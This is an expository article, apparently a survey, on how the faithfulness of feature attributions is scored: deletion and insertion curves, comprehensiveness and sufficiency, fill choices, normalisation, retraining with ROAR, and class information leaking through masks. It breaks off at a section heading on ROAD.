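# Automated Faithfulness Metrics for Feature Attributions and the Problem of Information Leakage

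## How feature attributions are made and how their faithfulness is scored

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The parts, called features, may be the words of a text, the pixels of a photograph or the measurements in a patient's file. Engineers use attributions to find errors in models too complicated to read directly, and a doctor may receive one with an automated diagnosis as a hint about which part of the scan the model relied on. Attributions can be wrong about the model, so researchers have devised automated metrics that score their faithfulness, meaning how accurately they reflect what the model did. Some authors call this fidelity.

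A film-review classifier, for example, outputs the probability that a review is positive. For "The plot wanders, but the acting is superb and the ending moved me" it outputs 0.90. An attribution for this prediction might score "superb" +0.37, "moved" +0.23, "wanders" −0.12 and every other word near zero. Often the reader sees only the top-scoring words, here "superb" and "moved", without their scores. This is called a highlight, or rationale. A highlight's mask records which word positions are kept and which are dropped, but not the words themselves.

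### Where the scores come from

Gradient methods start from the model's derivative, which measures how much the output would change if one input value changed by a tiny amount. The plain derivative can miss a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral input x′ (a black image, say), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients of the model F along the way:

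IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, this assigns x the full 1. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at x′.

Two other gradient methods recur in the literature. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reduces the speckle in gradient maps by adding random noise to copies of an image, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarser map. It takes the gradient of the score for a class the user chooses, with respect to the last convolutional layer, which is the last stage where an image network's internal values still correspond to places in the picture. It then uses that gradient to combine the layer's maps into a single heatmap, which is 14 by 14 cells in the older networks the paper describes.

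Removal methods need no access to the model's internals. They remove features, run the model again and attribute the change in output to the missing features. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes random subsets of the words in a text, or greys out random patches of an image, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. LIME, too, explains one class at a time.

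Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Their method, SHAP, measures how much the expected prediction changes when a feature is revealed, and averages that change over every order in which the features could be revealed. For example, if the rest of the film review stays in place, the output might be 0.30 without "superb" and "moved", 0.74 with only "superb" restored, 0.60 with only "moved" restored, and 0.90 with both. "Superb" adds 0.44 if restored first and 0.30 if restored second, so its share is the average, 0.37. "Moved" adds 0.30 if restored first and 0.16 if restored second, so its share is 0.23.

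A learned selector is a network trained to pick features. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, describes a design that Lei and colleagues proposed in 2016. One network chooses some of the words, and another predicts the label from those words alone. The two networks train together and need only the labels, so nobody has to highlight the important words by hand.

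All of these methods rest on assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace each family to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. An absent pixel could be black, have the average colour, or take a value from another image. Sarpong and Commey also report measurements by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (identical rankings would give 1). When methods disagree this much, users need a way to decide which one to believe.

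### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and consider it dangerous to mix the two. They argue that comparing a highlight with the words people would have marked tests plausibility, not faithfulness. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case.

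Agreement with human highlights cannot show faithfulness because a model may rely on different features from the ones people use. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the examples of a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and one that recognises a car by the road. If the classifier relied on the road, an accurate heatmap would highlight the road and score poorly against a human-drawn box around the car. A heatmap that covered the car would get full marks even if the model did not use the car at all. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. They also rule out tests that depend on the correct labels, because an explanation has to work for the model's wrong predictions too.

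Testing whether an explanation improves people's decisions does not measure its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make more accurate decisions, even though every highlight would misdescribe the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats usefulness to people, or utility, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

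An attribution could be checked against the model's true reasons, but these are usually unknown. Smilkov and colleagues could not tell whether the speckles in gradient maps were noise or exactly the pixels the network depends on, so they inspected 200 images and judged by eye whether the maps looked coherent, which is a test of plausibility. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the data, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead.

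Every faithfulness metric is therefore a proxy. It measures something one would expect of a faithful explanation, under assumptions that can fail. This is also why Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to stop judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will differ on some input, and the practical question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Recent definitions also refer to something easier to observe. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) refers to the model's behaviour on a particular input, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg refer to its reasoning process.

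### Deletion and insertion curves

Behaviour is what the most common metrics measure. If an attribution is right about which features mattered, removing them should change the output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a general procedure for images. They rank the regions of a picture by their scores and remove them one after another, most relevant first, running the model after each step. With f(x) for the class score of the intact picture and f(xₖ) for the score after k removals out of L, the measure is the average drop:

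area over the perturbation curve = 1/(L+1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x) − f(xₖ)]

A steep early fall in the score gives a large value, which counts in the heatmap's favour. Samek and colleagues also removed features in reverse order, starting with the least relevant. In this order, the score should stay high until near the end and then collapse. The area between the two curves shows how well the heatmap separates relevant features from irrelevant ones.

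In their main experiment, Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections. They overwrote regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours until they had replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. On one collection, removing regions in the order given by plain gradient maps did worse than removing them in random order. Samek and colleagues attributed this to differences between those images and the classifier's training data.

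The version by Petsiuk and colleagues is known as the deletion metric. It blackens the image a few pixels at a time, from most to least important, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better. Suppose a photograph of a goldfish is divided into four blocks, and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.00 as the blocks are blackened in the order given by a heatmap. The area is about 0.26. If a second heatmap's order takes the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.00, its area is about 0.61, which is worse. On the same numbers, the formula of Samek and colleagues gives 0.60 for the first heatmap and 0.32 for the second. Higher is better on that formula, so both metrics favor the first heatmap.

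The insertion metric instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first. A faster rise in the classifier's output for the class gives a larger area under the curve, which is a better score. Petsiuk and colleagues used different fill values (whatever replaces a removed feature) for the two metrics. They preferred blur for insertion because an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas can look like a balloon to the classifier. For deletion, blur removes too little, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. But black regions may make the image unlike anything the model trained on (out-of-distribution), so that the model's response means little.

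Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two metrics together with an attribution method called RISE, which averages thousands of random masks, each weighted by the model's output on the masked image. On ImageNet photographs with a standard network, ResNet50, RISE beat LIME and Grad-CAM on both metrics. It scored 0.108 on deletion, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.694 and 0.677. The shape of a heatmap can also affect these scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favours sharp maps that pick out a small decisive region, while insertion favours spread-out maps, which restore useful secondary detail to a blank picture sooner. This is the paper's explanation for why RISE does well on insertion while the paper's own method leads on deletion. It treats deletion as the better test because the early steps stay close to the original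 image.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung and colleagues condensed the same idea into a pair of numbers. Let x be the full input, r the highlighted words, and p the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for x. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the highlighted words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, and lower is better. In the film review, the full text scores 0.90, the text without "superb" and "moved" scores 0.30, and the two words alone score 0.85. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The model relied mostly on these two words, which are nearly enough on their own to produce the same result.

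Both formulas use the predicted class, so they work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Either score can be negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's highlights had a sufficiency of −0.154, which means that a rather weak model was more confident with only the highlighted fragments than with the whole passage.

A list of scores has no natural cut-off between highlighted and ignored words. DeYoung and colleagues suggest either keeping as many top-scoring words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset, or computing each metric for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaging the results, much as Samek and colleagues average over removal steps. They used the averaged version to compare several attributions of the same model on film reviews. In the table below, attention means the weights the network places on words as it combines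 them. Agreement with human highlights runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the words people marked rank near the top.

| Attribution | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

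Attention agrees best with people. LIME barely beats random scores on agreement but comes first on both faithfulness metrics, though its lead on sufficiency is tiny. We would expect this split from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, but on two of the benchmark's seven datasets, FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME also comes first on agreement. The faithfulness metrics also somewhat favor LIME, because it builds its scores from the model's outputs on texts with words missing, and the metrics use the same kind of outputs.

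Both metrics assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg find behind all tests of this type. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "magnificent", and either word is enough for a confident positive verdict. A highlight of "superb" alone then has excellent sufficiency but comprehensiveness near zero, because "magnificent" keeps the score high after "superb" is removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two metrics can even rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

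### Leakage

Leakage can also make a score misleading, even when the metric's arithmetic is sound. It happens when information about the answer reaches the evaluator, meaning the model or person whose predictions produce the score, by a route other than the content that the explanation shows. In encoding, the choice of features reveals the answer. For example, a selector could highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, and a predictor trained alongside it could learn the code and get the right label from "The" or "me". DeYoung and colleagues treated selectors of this kind as faithful by construction and did not compute faithfulness scores for them, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg warn that any such claim needs checking. True-label leakage happens when a user gives the correct label to a method that must be told which class to explain, such as LIME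 or Grad-CAM, so that the answer shapes the highlight before any evaluator receives it. Answer leakage, which is easier to see, occurs when a free-text explanation restates the verdict. Anyone who reads "The reviewer clearly loved this film" can guess the model's output without learning what the model relied on.

Two quantities help measure how much an explanation reveals about the label. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing, such as which words a highlight contains, reduces uncertainty about another, such as the label. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct label, so it is close to zero when that probability is high and falls far below zero when the model is confident in a wrong label.

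## Deletion tests: removing features from a fixed model

A deletion test changes only the model's input. In the goldfish example above, the tester blackened the block that ranked highest in the first heatmap, and the probability of "goldfish" fell from 0.90 to 0.40. The whole fall of 0.50 counts in the heatmap's favor. But if no training photograph contained a black square, the square itself may have caused part of the fall. If blackening a block of empty water had lowered the probability by 0.30, only 0.20 of the fall would be specific to the highest-ranked block. The same problem arises with text, where testers often replace words with mask tokens, which are placeholder symbols for a missing word. A review with half its words masked looks nothing like the reviews that an ordinary sentiment classifier was trained on.

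### Lost evidence or a strange input

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every photograph with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. Yet new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of what a network needs, so missing evidence cannot explain the original network's drop in accuracy. The new networks may have learned to use clues that the original ignored, so the gap between the old and new networks does not measure exactly how much the unfamiliar inputs hurt the original. Because the gap was so large, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model after every removal, a procedure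 called ROAR that has its own problems.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with a known correct ranking. Each example had 16 features that shared a source of noise, but only four carried a signal about the label. They fitted a linear model and deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. The fixed model's accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look fairly good, whereas retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were deleted.

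The deletion result may still be correct for this model. The 12 features without a signal carry the shared noise, and a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the other four. If the fitted model did this, it depended on those 12 features. The "correct" ranking describes which features are informative about the label, but a particular model may use others.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find the objection incomplete for a different reason. They point out that when a single trained model's output falls after features are replaced, the replacement clearly caused the fall. Asking what would have happened if masked inputs had been in the training distribution means asking about a different model.

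Hase and colleagues object that the score depends on the model's initial random weights and training settings, which should not affect it. Suppose an engineer trains BERT, a widely used language model, to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure how much the word "superb" matters, a tester replaces it with the mask token and compares the two outputs. The training data never contained the mask token, so the model's output for it comes largely from those initial weights and settings. If "superb" scores 0.95 and the mask token scores 0.50, the word's importance is 0.45. If the mask token scores 0.80 after another training run, the importance is 0.15, although both runs learned the same thing about "superb". Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from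 data.

A model's output on a masked input is part of its behaviour, so someone who defines faithfulness by behaviour could argue that it should count. But the score gives it as much weight as the output on the real input, which is the only input the attribution was meant to explain.

### What to put in place of a removed feature

The fill that replaces deleted pixels can determine which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on a ResNet50 with 11 fills, more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The fills included single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and versions of the image with scrambled frequencies. The rankings changed so much between fills that a researcher could pick a fill to favour a particular method. The test was just as unstable on a vision transformer, a network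 that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

This can happen even with a model simple enough to work out by hand. Let the output be 3a + b, and let an input have a = 0.2 and b = 0.9. If the fill is zero, deleting b lowers the output by 0.9 and deleting a lowers it by 0.6, so the best order starts with b. Integrated Gradients gives this order, because for a linear model it multiplies each weight by the feature's value. Now suppose the fill lowers the removed feature by 0.1 instead. Deleting a then lowers the output by 0.3 and deleting b lowers it by 0.1, so the best order starts with a, which is the order the plain gradient gives.

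Picard and colleagues give a general proof, for linear models, that the best attribution method in a deletion test depends on how removed features are filled in. With zero fill, methods that rank features by weight times value, including Integrated Gradients and RISE, get the best deletion score. With added random noise, only the weights matter, and they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. This second proof contains a sign error. The noise they specify lies between 0 and 1, so on average it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and the gradient's order then gets the worst deletion score. Their main conclusion still holds, because the best order is still different for the two fills.

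Insertion rankings were steadier on the ResNet50, but worryingly, this was because about 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the image was still far from anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues infer that the metric mostly reflects how quickly a method restores something the network can recognise. By contrast, most of the deletion score accumulates in the early steps, when the image is still nearly natural. A combined score, insertion minus deletion, also gave different rankings with different fills.

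A good fill has to remove information while keeping the image close to natural ones. Picard and colleagues measured information removal by the fall in the network's raw class scores, and closeness by the distance to the nearest known example in the network's internal representation. None of the existing fills did well on both measures, and those that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data. The network even confidently classified several fills when they covered the whole image. Generating a plausible background with a generative model does not solve the problem either. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, the model will replace the deleted snow with more snow, so the information the classifier uses will remain in the image.

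Their remedy is a fill image computed separately for each model. An optimiser adjusts the image to bring the values entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the strength of each frequency at the dataset average. They then use that image for every photograph. It balanced the two requirements better than the existing fills, but Picard and colleagues did not test whether deletion tests using it rank attribution methods correctly, which would require cases where the right ranking is known.

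For text, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the input was closer to the model's training data. Using mask tokens and blocking the model's attention to the removed words both worked well. Setting a word's vector to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using a mask token. Averaging over the words a language model predicted for the gap was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because wrong predictions add misleading evidence.

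### Scores that cannot be compared across models

Even if every masked input resembled the training data, the area over the perturbation curve would still depend on the model as well as the explanation. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with small models that output 1.0 when their four inputs all equal 1. They compute the measure by removing the features one at a time and averaging the fall in output over the steps.

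In the first model the inputs have weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The correct attribution removes the largest first, so the output has fallen by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after successive steps, an average of 0.75. In the second model the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the correct attribution produces falls of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both attributions are perfect, yet the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer features. The way a model combines features also matters:

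| Toy model | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(a or b) + 0.3(c or d) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(a and b) + 0.3(c and d) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for the "and" model gets a better comprehensiveness score than the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and that input:

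normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The perfect attributions of the first two models now both score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, which is feasible only for about a dozen words. For longer texts, beam search approximates the limits by building up the order word by word and keeping only the few best partial orders at each step. With five partial orders, a 512-token text took about ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor. For models trained on AG-News, a set of news articles, the search needed 1,000 partial orders before the limits settled.

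The study tested language models on five datasets. On short restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising often changed which models appeared to have more faithful explanations. For comprehensiveness on AG-News, the rank correlation between the models' raw and normalised rankings was only 0.25. The rankings of attribution methods within a single model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 across the five datasets.

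Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compared raw scores across models, including one by Hase and colleagues. They did not rerun these studies, so the conclusions are in doubt but have not been overturned. Normalisation also does not solve the problem of strange inputs, because the beam search that finds the limits masks words too.

### Perturbations that keep different amounts of text

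Unequal perturbations can distort comparisons within one model as well. Soft-NS and Soft-NC are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that use the attribution scores themselves as probabilities. For Soft-NS, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps its vector with probability 0.8 and otherwise has it set to zero. For Soft-NC the probabilities are reversed, so high-scoring words tend to disappear. Let Δ be the distance between the model's predictions for the next token on the original text and on the altered text, and let Δ₀ be that distance when every word vector is zero. Then

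Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ(high-scoring words kept)) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ(high-scoring words removed) / Δ₀

Higher values are better on both metrics. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) credits the metrics to Zhao and Shan and identifies a flaw in them. A method that doubles all its attribution scores keeps twice as many words, even though it ranks the words the same way. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random attribution scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132. Six established attribution methods kept between 8 and 21 words and got a Soft-NS between 0.032 and 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat random scores, with a Soft-NS of 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

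Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words. If each score is the probability of keeping a word, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 keep 1.5 words on average. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, which lowers the average to about one word and leaves the ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

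Random scores had the lowest average on the corrected Soft-NS for both language models tested, but on the corrected Soft-NC they beat three of the eight other methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC on both models. On one of them, its lead came entirely from BoolQ, where removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them. Across the other four datasets it would rank fourth. Huang and Chan also used these metrics to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model. The corrected metrics still set word vectors to zero, an approach that did badly in the comparison by Hase and colleagues.

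### Training the model to accept masked inputs

The most direct fix is to train the model on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example that keeps the label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness fell by as much as 24.16 points for highlights found by random search. Hase and colleagues think this happened because unfamiliar inputs had made high scores too easy to reach. They may be right, but they are comparing raw scores across models, which Edin and colleagues warn against.

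*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and never removes more in the test than in training. Suppose training hid at most 10% of a 1,000-pixel image, and a heatmap highlights 400 pixels. The test then removes at most 100 of those 400, chosen at random. Because the training masks do not depend on any attribution method, one fine-tuned copy can be used to compare them all.

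To check the metric, they added increasing amounts of random noise to a heatmap and tested whether the metric ranked the cleaner versions higher. A correlation of −1 means a perfect ranking and +1 a completely reversed one. For Grad-CAM heatmaps on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the ordinary removal test scored +0.81, meaning it mostly ranked the noisier heatmaps higher, while F-Fidelity scored −0.60. On a sentiment dataset, the ordinary test already ranked the versions perfectly, so the damage from strange inputs varies a good deal. The check assumes that the original heatmap was reasonably faithful, since otherwise noise would not make it worse.

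The drawback of this repair is that the score describes the fine-tuned copy instead of the original model. For example, the original model might rely only on "superb" in the earlier review that contains both "superb" and "magnificent". Training on masked reviews teaches the copy to use "magnificent" whenever "superb" is missing. An attribution that correctly highlights "superb" then gets a poor comprehensiveness score, because the copy's confidence stays high when that word is removed.

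In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) avoid the mismatch by fine-tuning the model on masked texts and deploying that same model. In each training batch, they leave half the texts intact and mask the rest at rates drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. This did not reduce ordinary performance on 16 datasets, though training took about twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic tasks. They also ran a statistical test comparing the model's activations on the masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained with masking passed consistently. The test can detect inputs that are unfamiliar to the model, but passing it does not prove that the inputs are familiar.

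With this model, Madsen and colleagues mask the top-ranked words in steps, recompute the attribution after each step, and measure how far performance falls below its level under random masking. On a sentiment dataset, the area between the two curves was 12.2 points for the plain gradient and 51.6 for a method that masks one word at a time. The masking method has the same built-in advantage here as LIME has on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Because the model is trained on masked inputs, a developer could also shape its responses to them to inflate its scores. The test works only on models trained this way, so a hospital that already runs an ordinary classifier would have to replace it to use the test.

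## Retraining after removal: ROAR and the class information in the mask

Remove and Retrain (ROAR), the metric that Hooker and colleagues proposed, tests an attribution by training new networks on images without the pixels it ranks highest. A network that has seen grey pixels throughout its training should treat them as blanks, so its accuracy should fall only if the missing pixels held evidence that it cannot find elsewhere. The procedure has four steps:

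1. Train a classifier on the original images and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method scores.

Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels from images in ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), and trained five networks for each setting. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge filter, neither of which depends on the model. The table gives the new networks' accuracy in percent with 90% of the pixels removed. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their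 mean.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Removing random pixels lowered accuracy after retraining more than removing the pixels that the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients ranked highest. Ordinary SmoothGrad made both methods even worse. Squaring a single map before ranking, which has the same effect as ignoring the sign of its scores, made the plain methods slightly better than random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the controls by a wide margin. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered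 pixels, but they could not explain why.

### A different network from the one being explained

ROAR never runs the original classifier on an altered image. In 2019, a reviewer of the paper by Hooker and colleagues objected that ROAR therefore does not test faithfulness to that classifier. The reviewer asked about a network that classifies handwritten digits by looking only at a decoy patch in the corner of the image. A faithful attribution highlights the corner. ROAR greys out the corner in every image, and a new network trained on the altered images learns to read the digit instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful attribution gets a bad score.

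Hooker and colleagues concede that the two networks differ, but argue that the result is still informative. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely useful to the original network. Otherwise, either those pixels were not useful to it or the same information exists elsewhere in the image. They expect such duplicated information to produce a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy is removed, which is one reason for testing several removal levels. In the reviewer's example, though, the drop may come very late, because a faithful attribution gives the digit no importance and so does not prioritize its pixels for removal.

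ROAR can also give a better score to an attribution that contains no information about the model than to a faithful one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two pixels, each of which is 0 or 1 at random. The label always equals the first pixel, and the second is irrelevant. Suppose half of the models under study rely on the first pixel and half on the second. With faithful attributions, ROAR removes whichever pixel each model relied on, so in half of the cases the first pixel survives and a new network can predict the label perfectly. If every attribution instead ranks the first pixel higher, regardless of the model, the new network always drops to chance. This constant attribution therefore gets the better ROAR score.

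ROAR therefore measures how well a ranking finds the information about the label in a dataset. A doctor who wants to know which measurements predict a disease may need that, but it does not measure whether the ranking is faithful to a particular model.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) describes Recursive ROAR, a variant for text that computes new attributions after each round of removal and retraining. In the digit example, the second round would explain a network that relies on the digit, so the digit would be removed next and accuracy would fall. On a medical dataset with many redundant words, Recursive ROAR gave clearly different results from ordinary ROAR. It handles redundancy better, but after the first round it no longer explains the original network.

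### How the mask gives away the class

Retraining also lets class information leak through the mask. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with a grey patch, on the left of every "left" image and on the right of every "right" image. The retrained network can still infer the class from the position of the patch. Its accuracy never falls, so ROAR gives the good attribution the worst possible score.

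To separate this effect from the one ROAR is meant to measure, let C be the class, M the mask, and x′ the altered image that the new network receives. Rong and colleagues use mutual information, written I, as a stand-in for the accuracy that the best possible classifier could reach. The two are closely linked: with two equally likely classes, half a bit of information about the class allows an accuracy between 75% and 89%. They then show that

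I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

or, in words,

evaluation outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

The evaluation outcome is everything the altered image reveals about the class. Feature information, which Rong and colleagues want to measure, is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the fill makes the mask obvious, the mask adds nothing for that person, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full toward the evaluation outcome.

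The left-or-right example shows how the terms combine. Its two classes are equally likely, so the class label carries one bit of information. Suppose the background is the same for both classes.

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Evaluation outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible grey patch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Fill that hides the patch completely | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |

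The attribution removed the same pixels in both rows, but only the second row's score counts this as finding the object. The formula separates feature information from mask information less cleanly when the remaining pixels also reveal the class. If the backgrounds differed between "left" and "right" images, feature information would still be zero, because the mask alone would already reveal the class. The formula would then assign accuracy to the mask that the background alone could have produced.

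Leakage always raises the retrained network's accuracy, but its effect on the score depends on the order of removal. ROAR removes the most relevant pixels first and treats high accuracy as a sign of a poor attribution, so leakage lowers the score. If the least relevant pixels are removed first, high accuracy is instead a sign of a good attribution, and leakage raises the score. Rong and colleagues imagine an attribution that masks pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. This attribution doesn't sensibly identify which pixels matter, but a retrained network can infer the class from the mask, so the attribution can get a perfect score when the least relevant pixels are removed first. This is an example of encoding, which is formally defined later, along with a proof that ROAR can rank encoding explanations too high.

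Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their original network, a ResNet-18, classified about 85% of the full images correctly. They then trained a network on the masks alone, which marked each pixel only as kept or removed. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, this network reached almost 80% accuracy. When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, another network could tell them from original pixels with almost no errors, so a retrained classifier can easily recover the mask. The ROAR curve for the same attribution method is correspondingly flat. The retrained classifier scored 74.94% with a tenth of the pixels removed and 74.95% with half removed.

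The leak is sometimes smaller. On ImageNet, the fill was just as visible, but networks retrained after SmoothGrad-Squared removed 90% of the pixels reached only 11% accuracy, so they cannot have gotten much class information from those masks. For text, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* reports leakage for some combinations of model and dataset, with less on real datasets than on synthetic ones.

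### Hiding the mask: noisy linear imputation and ROAD

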